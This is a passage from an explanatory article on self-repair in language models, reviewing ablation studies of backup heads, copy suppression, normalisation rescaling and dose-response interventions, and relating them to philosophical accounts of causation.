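The Chinchilla experiment used one model and one kind of prompt, and ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, went on to ablate individual heads while models processed ordinary text. They used GPT-2, Llama and the Pythia models, a family that comes in many sizes. For several of these they measured a million tokens of The Pile, the large text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. Where McGrath and colleagues had followed the model's top-ranked token, they followed the token that actually came next. They resampled each head's output from unrelated text and calculated

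self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The meaning of self-repair's sign depends on whether the head raises or lowers the correct logit. If a head raises it by 0.5 and ablating the head raises it by a further 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head contributed, and the model does better without the head. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, since later components have made the drop larger. For a head that lowers the correct logit by 0.5, a negative value has the opposite meaning. Removing that head should raise the logit by 0.5, and if the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is again −0.3, but here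 later components have partly offset the ablation.

Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged over the 2% of tokens where a given head's direct effect was highest, so that they measured repair of the head's function and not mostly noise. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family and at every size they tested. The repair was nearly always partial, and ablating the heads still made the models slightly but noticeably worse. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. No attention or MLP layer follows those heads, but the final normalisation step compensates for some of the damage by rescaling whatever remains.

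Rushing and Nanda found little other regularity, and say that a neat hypothesis such as "all late heads are repaired by 70%" is immediately false. The amount of repair varied between heads, and for a single head it varied enormously from one token to the next. Some tokens showed hardly any repair, while others showed overcorrection. Head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia-410M has significant direct effects, but its direct effect on a token showed no clear relation to how ablating it changed the logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair this head almost completely.

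The variation makes percentages hard to interpret. If a head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit rises by 0.1 after the ablation, the repair is 1,100% of the direct effect, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. For one analysis, Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100%. With this limit, an average of 30% could mean that every token recovers 30% of its loss, or that 30% of tokens recover all of it and the rest recover none.

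The 70% restoration in Chinchilla should therefore not be used as a correction factor. Dividing an arbitrary head's total effect by 0.3 will not reliably give its direct effect. To know how much of a head's contribution an ablation misses, one has to measure both effects for that head on the inputs in question.

### How widespread and how complete repair is

Rushing and Nanda warn that many instances of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of an intervention that pushes the model off-distribution. In those cases, an apparent failure of the second premise would be a failure of the first.

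Some evidence counts against this for at least part of the effect. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) damaged heads without removing them. They took the ten heads in Pythia-410M that contribute most to the correct name in indirect-object sentences and rounded their weights to 4-bit precision with a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so later components offset about two thirds of the damage even though the heads were still running. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests a different explanation, that networks react to any disturbance of a certain size. It compares ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size and at the same place that are unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on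 the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

Models differ in how much of the damage they repair. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models that had each lost a contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for all of it, while in the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss still reached the output. When they ablated many heads at once in GPT-2 XL, the average margin stayed positive even where the lost contributions alone would have made it negative.

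Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that they do not see self-repair for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, or for heads that pass on information about the previous token.

The evidence is most contradictory for tabular foundation models, transformers that take a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the rest. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped single layers in six such models and trained a separate decoder for each layer to get a prediction at every depth. Performance often dropped just after the skipped layer and recovered in later layers. They concluded that self-repair generally occurs unless the first layer is removed.

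However, the score can drop and then recover without any layer responding to the damage. Suppose each of ten layers adds 1 to the margin in favour of the right label, and the score reaches its maximum once the margin is 5. In the intact network, this happens after layer 5. If a researcher skips layer 4 and every other layer still adds 1, the margin after layer 5 is only 4 and the score is lower, but after layer 6 the score is back at its maximum.

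Another test in 2026 measured total and direct effects in four tabular models, two of them also among the six, on 15 datasets. The total effect was very rarely smaller than the direct effect. Layers with a clear direct effect but almost no total effect made up 11% of cases in one model and 2% or less in the other three. Much more often (16% to 78% of cases), a layer had little effect of either kind, so there was hardly any loss to repair. The test was small and covered only tasks with two possible labels, but it measured the quantity at issue, and it suggests that tabular models tolerate the loss of a layer mostly for reasons other than self-repair.

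Definitions also differ in which layers' changes they count. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks a "Hydra score" while small models train, which is the largest average increase in any later layer's contribution after an ablation. That score can be high in a network where one layer compensates and several others do worse. The same network would show no repair, or breakage, by Rushing and Nanda's formula.

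### What direct effects miss

All the measurements in Chinchilla, GPT-2, Llama and Pythia detect repair by its effect on the logits. A network could also repair an intermediate signal, and then these measurements can fail completely.

A head that detects the repeated "John" has a direct effect of zero. If another head supplies the same signal after the first is ablated, the name movers work as before and the logit doesn't change. Δlogit and ΔDE are then both zero, so measured self-repair is zero even though the compensation was perfect. If the second head supplies only half the signal, and the logit falls by 0.7 instead of the 1.4 it would have fallen without compensation, the formula gives −0.7. This counts as breakage, even though the compensation halved the damage.

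McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the hydra effect occurs for features as well as for logits. They say the later attention layer in their examples may restore features that the ablated layer would have provided, as well as its effect on the output, and that finding out would require ablating several parts together. Rushing and Nanda call their restriction to direct effects a strong limitation. The published amounts of repair are therefore net effects on the output, and give little information about how much compensation takes place inside the network.

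Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the readout has biased the search for compensating components as well. Direct effects become less reliable the further a component is from the output, which in their view explains why earlier studies found such components only in late layers. They therefore measure a downstream unit's total effect, which includes every route by which it influences the output. After altering an upstream neuron, they swap the downstream unit's value for the one it takes on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and record how much the margin falls. They make the same swap in the intact network, and the difference between the two results is the change in the unit's total contribution. They found responses of this kind in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. However, they chose which units to test partly by the words each unit's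 weights promote at the output, so their search may have kept some of the bias towards late layers that they criticise.

### When ablation can still rank components

Researchers looking for a circuit often need to know only which components matter, not the exact size of their effects. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair does limited harm here because importance is extremely heavy-tailed. A few components have very large effects and most have almost none, so even if repair substantially reduces the measured effects, the same components usually stand out.

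If later components restore a fraction r of a component's direct contribution d, ablating that component reduces the logit by d × (1 − r). When r is the same for every component, ranking components by ablation effect gives the same order as ranking them by direct contribution. When r varies, a component with a large enough lead still ranks higher. For example, if a component contributes 3 logits and 70% of that is restored, its ablation effect is 0.9, which is still larger than that of an unrepaired component that contributes 0.5. At these repair rates, the first component ranks higher as long as it contributes more than 3.3 times as much as the second.

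Ablation can rank components of similar importance in the wrong order. If two heads contribute 0.5 and 0.4, and the network compensates for 70% of the loss of the first but none of the loss of the second, ablation measures them at 0.15 and 0.4. A cut-off between those values excludes the head that contributes more. Averaging over more text reduces the effect of variation between tokens but doesn't correct the ranking, because the difference in repair is systematic. If repair is complete, even a component that contributes 3 logits ranks level with one that contributes nothing. Rushing and Nanda accept that this can happen on narrow tasks, which most studies of circuits use.

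McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more likely to withstand ablation. If they are right, r is highest where d is highest, and the gaps that keep the ranking intact shrink. Neither study measured how strong this tendency is across individual heads, so the heavy-tail argument is a reasonable default, but it isn't reliable for a particular circuit without also checking direct effects.

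The problem grows when an automated search removes components one by one in order of total effect. After the first few removals, the remaining components are already compensating, so the search is ranking the parts of a damaged network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deliberately uses this compensation by removing a task's main circuit and looking for components that were weak before but become important afterwards. Some of these may have almost no direct or total effect in the intact network, in which case single ablations would rank them near the bottom however accurate the measurements were.

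## What produces the compensation

Self-repair can come from later components adding more support for the answer or subtracting less from it, or from the final normalisation step. These mechanisms have similar effects on the output, but they imply different things about what the ablated component contributed before ablation.

### Backup heads

Rushing and Nanda report that the heads Wang and colleagues called backup name movers in the IOI circuit sometimes copy names on ordinary text in the intact network. Despite their name, then, these heads can copy names before anything is ablated, although they mostly don't do so on IOI prompts.

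To find out what suppresses the backup heads, Rushing and Nanda fed them the same stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy names. This is equivalent to deleting everything that the layers in between had added, so something in those additions must normally suppress the backup heads. They suggest that both groups of heads respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which come first, cancel the signal once they have copied the name. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment deletes the output of every component in between, so it doesn't show that the name movers are the cause.

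Gupta and colleagues ran a narrower test on the Pythia models. They compared two interventions on retrieval heads, the counterparts of the name movers in these larger networks. A full ablation zeroed the heads' outputs for the whole network, while a "path cut" removed them only from the input of selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly after the path cut. In these models, then, the backups respond to changes that the missing output causes elsewhere in the network, not to the missing output itself. The test does not identify where those changes occur.

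### Suppression that weakens

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues explained why head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name. They called the mechanism copy suppression. Heads in earlier layers write a prediction, such as "Mary", into the residual stream at the last position. If that token also occurs earlier in the text, the suppression head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

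The head depends on the prediction to find its target. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, when McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to the head's input with a baseline, the head attended about equally to both names. Because it no longer singles out the correct name, the margin between the names falls by less than the name movers' own contribution.

MLP layers also contain this kind of opposition, the erasure seen in the earlier toy function, but it can be partial. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a later component cancels 70% of what an early one adds to a logit. If ablating the early component also stops the later one, the logit falls by only 30% of the early component's direct effect. This repair requires the later component to depend on the early one. If a third component drove both, ablating the early one would leave the opposition in place and there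 would be no repair.

Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer that compensated most. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised it. A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest one alone made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

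No fixed set of neurons made the repairs. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change a little, in directions that largely cancel out.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before a network converts the stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that is left. For a head with no attention or MLP layer after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

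Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where *logit* is the correct token's logit in the intact run and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. A change of 2% in the scale has offset 38% of the head's direct effect.

When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components usually do too, so the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, and ablating it tends to shrink the stream. Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zeroing a positive contribution sometimes raised the correct token's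 logit.

Averaged over many layers and models, this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider the figure rough because it rests on the capped percentages described earlier. They had expected attention and MLP layers to produce nearly all self-repair, and the result made them more cautious about describing self-repair as something networks are built to do.

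Rescaling multiplies the logits by practically the same factor. This can make the network more confident, but it doesn't restore any of the lost information, so it can't bring back a name that the network no longer favours. It therefore affects scores based on logits much more than scores based on accuracy. Researchers can exclude this effect by freezing S at its value from the intact run.

### Dividing up the repair

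Gupta and colleagues measured these mechanisms together on IOI prompts. They divide the effect of damaging the retrieval heads into five quantities, all measured in logits of margin between the correct name and the repeated one:

- the **deficit** D, the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose;
- the **suppression release** R, the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less than before;
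- the **backup response** B, the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers;
- the **normalisation** term N, the change that the components' contributions leave unexplained when one reads them at the original scale;
- the **output harm** H, the fall in the margin itself.

They are related by

H = D − R − B − N.

The equation holds by construction, because N is defined as the remainder. The experiments measure how large the terms are. Zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 of this, the backup response 0.51 and normalisation the remaining 0.14.

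The suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits in the intact network, so the ablation released about three quarters of that suppression. This release can't grow any further once the suppression reaches zero. When twenty or more heads were ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. The normalisation term never exceeded 0.21, and beyond about 140 heads it turned slightly negative and added to the harm.

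Besides backups, the "backup response" includes retrieval heads that survived the ablation, erasure neurons that erase less after it, and any head that opposes the answer but fails the test for copy suppression. The 0.51 is therefore an upper estimate of net recruitment only if none of these other changes were negative, which is unlikely.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the responses protect the answer. In six Pythia models they damaged the retrieval heads by about 0.8 logits, and then repeated the damage while holding the responding heads at their intact outputs at the last position. Three of the models illustrate how much the results differ:

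| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit (D) | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.851 |
| Suppression release (R) | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.076 |
| Backup response (B) | 0.161 | 1.021 | 0.144 |
| Normalisation (N) | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Output harm (H) | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.581 |
| H with backup heads held | 0.078 | −0.125 | 0.878 |
| H with backup and suppression heads held | 0.728 | 0.815 | 1.018 |

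Harm is negative when the margin is larger after the damage than before it. Both of the smaller models overcompensated. Pythia-410M did so mostly by releasing suppression, while Pythia-1B relied on other heads.

In Pythia-1B, the suppression heads play no part in the repair, judging by R. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented the backup response, the margin did not fall below its original value. It fell only when they held the suppression heads fixed as well, and then by about the whole deficit. The likely explanation is that the suppression heads keep suppressing the prediction when the backup head restores it, but suppress it less when the backup head does not respond. This accounting therefore shows only how the repair was divided in one run, and a mechanism that contributed nothing in that run may still be able to repair most of the damage.

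### Repair and model size

Gupta and colleagues compared models at a deficit of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while about 0.38 of the loss remained in Pythia-12B.

Much of the difference between the models comes from suppression. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, a quarter of the margin, but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. Release alone leaves about 27% of the deficit unrepaired at 410M and nearly 90% at 12B.

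The backup response is also smaller in larger models. In the experiment with deficits of about 0.8, changes in other attention heads offset roughly all the damage that suppression release had left unrepaired in the three smallest models, but only about a tenth of it in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. The large models still have backups, though. At 12B, attention heads outside the damaged and suppressing groups added a net of only 0.07 logits, yet preventing 34 of them from responding increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that cancel, but they did not test this.

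These results come from one retrieval task with templated prompts and one trained model of each size. The confidence intervals measure variation between prompts, so they don't measure how much Pythia models of the same size would vary between training runs. For OPT, a second family, the ablation check measures only the deficit left after suppression release, which increases with size, and not how much damage reaches the output. Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits provides some evidence about the damage that reaches the output. The share of the deficit that became output harm rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest, and from 55% to 91% in Pythia.

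How much a model repairs may depend on the task and the type of damage as much as on its size, so it would be premature to conclude that large models generally repair less. McGrath and colleagues saw about 70% of the lost logits restored in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, which is almost the same size, about two thirds of the deficit reached the output. These results don't contradict each other, because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and tested factual recall.

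### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares only two states of a component, intact and replaced, so it cannot show whether a later component responds in proportion to the loss or only when the loss is large enough. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the intervention.

They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If the component's value is a(x) on one prompt and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). They then set the component to

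m − (λ/2) × Δ,

where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the component has its original value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes between the two answers, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other prompt. Every replacement value v corresponds to a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The component described earlier outputs 10 on half the inputs and 12 on the other half, so its midpoint is 11. Mean ablation is therefore a dose of 0, and resampling gives a dose of +1 or −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −11 on the inputs where the component outputs 12, which reverses the signal and magnifies it elevenfold. On the other inputs it is a dose of +11, which magnifies the signal elevenfold without reversing it.

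In real networks, even mean ablation is neutral only on average. Ahmad and colleagues scored the mean ablation of two name mover heads in GPT-2 small on this scale, and 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

Their main experiments use a different task, in which Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that account for a little over half of the margin between "true" and "false". They set the core to a chosen dose and used the swap described earlier to measure a later unit's total contribution E to the margin. For doses between −1 and +1 they propose that

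E = own + γ × λ.

Here *own* is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit is called a counterweight if γ is negative, since it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and counted 68 as following this law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a unit if its γ differed reliably from zero, which shows that the unit responds to the dose but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

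A line is thus a good approximation, but other smooth curves do better. On the same held-out doses, a quadratic had about a sixth of the line's error, and joining the neighbouring measurements had about a quarter. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a line does not fit the data better than other smooth curves.

They repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the strongest response, with γ = −0.89, seven times the next largest value. Two backup name movers showed no measurable response. The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the intervention also covered head 10.7.

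### Released opposition or a recruited backup

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that later units already counteract the core in the intact network. On this view, self-repair occurs because ablation removes what those units counteract, so their opposition stops. The alternative is that ablation activates backups that were previously inactive.

In one sense the compensation must be standing, since the weights are frozen and each component applies the same function before and after the ablation. The disagreement has content only if it concerns the shape of that function, or how much the component contributes in the intact network. A negative γ does not settle the second point. At λ = +1 the unit contributes own + γ, which is zero whenever own = −γ. Three of the counterweights show the range:

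| Unit | own | γ | E, intact (λ = +1) | E, signal removed (λ = 0) | E, signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 38, neuron 7088 | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.848 | −0.195 | 0.458 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Mistral, layer 22, a direction in head 20 | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.385 |

(The values of E are those on the fitted lines, and the line for the last unit fits less well than the other two.)

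The Gemma neuron, whose output promotes the word "wrong", fits the description of standing opposition. It works against the correct verdict in the intact network and does so less once the core's signal is gone. The Mistral neuron contributes practically nothing in the intact network and 0.095 once the signal is gone, so it is a backup component by the usual definition. The Mistral head direction already supports the answer in the intact network and supports it more after the loss, much like the later attention layers in the hydra effect.

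We can describe Mistral's neuron either as containing a standing opposition of 0.093 that cancels a standing support of 0.095, or as "dormant until something removes the core's signal". Both descriptions fit the same measurements, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Intermediate doses can distinguish a linear response from a switch. If the response is linear, the Mistral neuron should contribute about 0.05 when the core's signal is weakened to λ = +½. If it is a switch that triggers only at some lower dose, the neuron should still contribute almost nothing. For a typical unit, Ahmad and colleagues' fitted lines missed the half-dose results by 9% of the unit's response range, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp threshold at the same dose on every prompt.

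However, each of those results is an average over several hundred prompt pairs. Suppose a backup switches on abruptly on every prompt, but at a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. If those doses are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response is a straight line. To rule out abrupt switching, researchers would need response curves for single prompts, with enough doses close to +1 to detect a flat stretch before the rise.

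Ahmad and colleagues also show that the weights partly predict the size of γ. It tends to be larger when the direction the core writes more closely matches the directions a later unit reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation. It doesn't distinguish opposition from recruitment, because a dormant backup also needs some connection through which losing the core can affect it.

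### What a small loss implies about the ablated head

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin, and ablating it reduces the margin by only 0.3. A counterweight and a recruited backup could each explain this:

| | With a counterweight | With a recruited backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Head ablated, the other component free to respond | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
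| Loss | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Head ablated, the other component held at its intact value | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Loss | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When a counterweight produces the compensation, 0.3 is the head's true net contribution. Whenever the head adds 1.0 to the margin, it also causes the counterweight to subtract 0.7. Treating the direct effect of 1.0 as the head's importance would therefore overstate it.

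If the backup is recruited only when the head is removed, the head supplies the whole 1.0 in the intact network and the backup supplies nothing. The loss of 0.3 correctly measures how much worse the network does without the head, but it understates the head's contribution to the intact network by a factor of more than three.

Preventing the response gives a loss of 1.0 in both cases. So the experiments in which Gupta and colleagues held heads at their intact outputs show that the responses protect the answer, but not which kind of response occurred. As with the two toy functions, the kind depends on what the other component contributed before the ablation, here −0.7 or 0. In terms of the dose, the relevant quantity is own + γ, and the sign of γ alone can mislead. The Mistral neuron is classed as a counterweight by its slope, but for this purpose it belongs with the recruited backups.

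The difference matters in the two smaller Pythia models. In both, the margin rose slightly after the damage, so total effects alone would suggest that the retrieval heads are useless for the task. In Pythia-410M this is nearly true of their net contribution, because suppression had been cancelling most of the 0.8 logits they add. In Pythia-1B, other heads replaced the lost contribution, so the retrieval heads probably did supply the answer in the intact network. However, nearly all of that positive response came from a single head. If that head had been opposing the answer before the damage, Pythia-1B would resemble Pythia-410M, and the size of the response alone cannot rule this out.

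### Why networks repair themselves

Training with dropout favors networks that have spare routes to the same answer, but the Chinchilla results show that self-repair does not require dropout. Measuring how much dropout adds would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

A broader version of the idea is that networks learn to recover because they encounter some kind of damage in training, such as misspelt or garbled text. Garg and Beck (2026) provide indirect evidence against this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained small transformers without MLP layers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers in the prompt. Their larger model still continued half of the sequences correctly with 40% of the positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it tolerated 90%. So exposure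 to damage helps a great deal, but some robustness develops without it.

Garg and Beck damaged the input and left the network intact, so their work is only loosely comparable to ablation. A number sequence also repeats its rule many times, so a model may be able to continue it from the undamaged numbers without repairing anything.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers do much the same kind of work. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an earlier head fails to make its correction, more error remains, which a later head can correct. Self-repair would then be a side effect of ordinary processing and would not require components dedicated to dealing with damage.

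Some evidence supports this. Language models build up their predictions gradually over the layers, and the backup heads copy names when they receive the stream that the name movers would have read. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into the stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added. This is what one would expect if the output also signals that the head's task is complete.

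But other heads contribute more when they receive their own output. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the apparent lack of repair for induction heads and previous-token heads, and with circuits like the one for IOI, where some heads depend on specific results from earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such steps may be too basic, or too complicated, for several layers to share. This is plausible, but the hypothesis then makes few firm predictions about which components a network will repair.

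Gupta and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for copy suppression, which is that it may develop to correct an overshoot in the margin before the output. The repair after an ablation would then be a by-product. When they converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, the average margin in the four smaller Pythia models rose above its final value and then fell back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, which have little suppression, the margin reaches its maximum only at the output. Overshoot and suppression also broadly rise and fall together during training.

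That is a correlation between two measurements, since nobody intervened on the training. The overshoot also depends on the measure used. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens, instead of with the repeated name, the average score peaked at the last layer in every model. Any overshoot therefore seems to concern the choice between the two names, not the network's confidence in the correct name.

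## When several components could each do the job

The argument's third premise is that no other component could do the same job, so an unchanged score means the ablated component has no role. Philosophers of causation have a standard counterexample to this kind of inference. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, yet her throw may well have broken it.

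In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies two versions of a story about two people throwing rocks at a bottle to neural networks. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit the bottle at once, and either alone would have broken it. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, so one cause acts and a second would have acted in its absence. Mueller classes backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. He knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thinks parallel causes in networks usually add up, in which case ablating any one of them has a measurable effect.

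### A network with two sufficient units

Suppose units A and B each output 0 or 1, and the network's output y is the larger of the two (a logical OR). In the overdetermined version, both units output 1. In the preempted version, B outputs 1 only when A outputs 0.

| Run | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | a = 1, b = 1, y = 1 | a = 1, b = 0, y = 1 |
| A ablated | a = 0, b = 1, y = 1 | a = 0, b = 1, y = 1 |
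| B ablated | a = 1, b = 0, y = 1 | a = 1, b = 0, y = 1 |
| Both ablated | a = 0, b = 0, y = 0 | a = 0, b = 0, y = 0 |
| A ablated, B held at its intact value | a = 0, b = 1, y = 1 | a = 0, b = 0, y = 0 |

A researcher who ablates A or B alone will identify neither unit. Ablating them together identifies both, but the result is the same in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the researcher has to look at what B outputs in the intact network, or hold B's output at that value while ablating A.

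Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, a simple ablation would find the active cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup replaces only part of what is lost, but if it replaces everything, as it does here, ablating one component at a time reveals neither.

A joint ablation also has to include every substitute. If any one of three units is enough to keep y at 1, ablating two of them leaves y unchanged, so a researcher who tested every pair would see no effect.

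The scoring rule can create the same pattern in a network whose components' effects add up. Suppose two heads each add 0.6 to the margin between the right and wrong name, and everything else subtracts 0.2. The margin is 1.0 with both heads, 0.4 with one, and −0.2 with neither. Measured by accuracy, this is an OR, because the network answers correctly as long as either head remains. But removing either head lowers the margin by 0.6, so ablating one head at a time is enough to detect both if we measure the margin instead.

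Mueller argues that continuous scores do not solve the problem, because variables with similar effects remain hard to find one at a time, for example when their combined signal levels off. Researchers also usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns a continuous score back into a yes or no. He also argues against accepting a few missed components to save compute. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search by single ablations would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

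### Three notions of cause

Whether A and B count as causes depends on what "cause" means. An ordinary ablation applies the *but-for* test from law, under which A caused the outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without A. Neither unit passes this test in either version of the network.

A second approach looks for a necessary element of a sufficient set. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts attribute to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. In his notation,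 A is an INUS condition of P if

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions that A needs, and Y for all the other ways of bringing about P. He also covers the simpler case of our network, where A needs no X.

Mackie argues that when people say A caused a particular event, they usually also imply that no alternative set of sufficient conditions was present. This excludes both units in the overdetermined network, because each is an alternative to the other. The legal scholar Richard Wright later proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which drops that requirement. Under this test, A is a cause if it was a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions that was actually present, so both units count as causes.

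Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revises a definition of *actual causation* that he had developed with Judea Pearl. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables W (possibly empty) such that, if we hold W at the values it actually had, changing X would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x also meets these conditions.

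For Suzy and Billy, Halpern adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. When Suzy's rock arrives first, this variable's actual value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would shatter without it whichever variables we held at their actual values. In the overdetermined case, neither unit is a cause by itself, but a = 1 and b = 1 are a cause together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

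| Test | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | neither | neither |
| Mackie, for a particular event | neither | A |
| Wright | A and B separately | A |
| Halpern | A and B jointly | A |

The results under Mackie's analysis and Wright's test depend on using the units' outputs as the conditions. If "B is ready to act" counts as a condition, it was present and sufficient in the preempted network too. A is then no longer the cause under Mackie's analysis, and B, the idle backup, also counts as a cause under Wright's test.

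*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that questions of actual causation always concern one actual context. For a network, that context is a particular input, so a head can be a cause of the answer on one prompt and a dormant backup on another.

### Holding the backup still

In the preempted network, A passes Halpern's test because we hold B at its actual value of 0. Researchers measure a component's direct effect in the same way, by holding everything downstream of it at its actual value. If the direct effect is large enough to change the outcome, the component is an actual cause of that outcome on that input.

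A component with no direct or total effect can still be an actual cause, because Halpern's definition lets us choose which variables to hold fixed. For example, a head that detects the repeated "John" shows neither effect if it has a perfect backup. But if a researcher ablates the head, holds only the backup detector at its value from the intact network and lets the name movers respond, the margin may fall, which would make the head an actual cause. This test is difficult because the researcher must know which component to hold.

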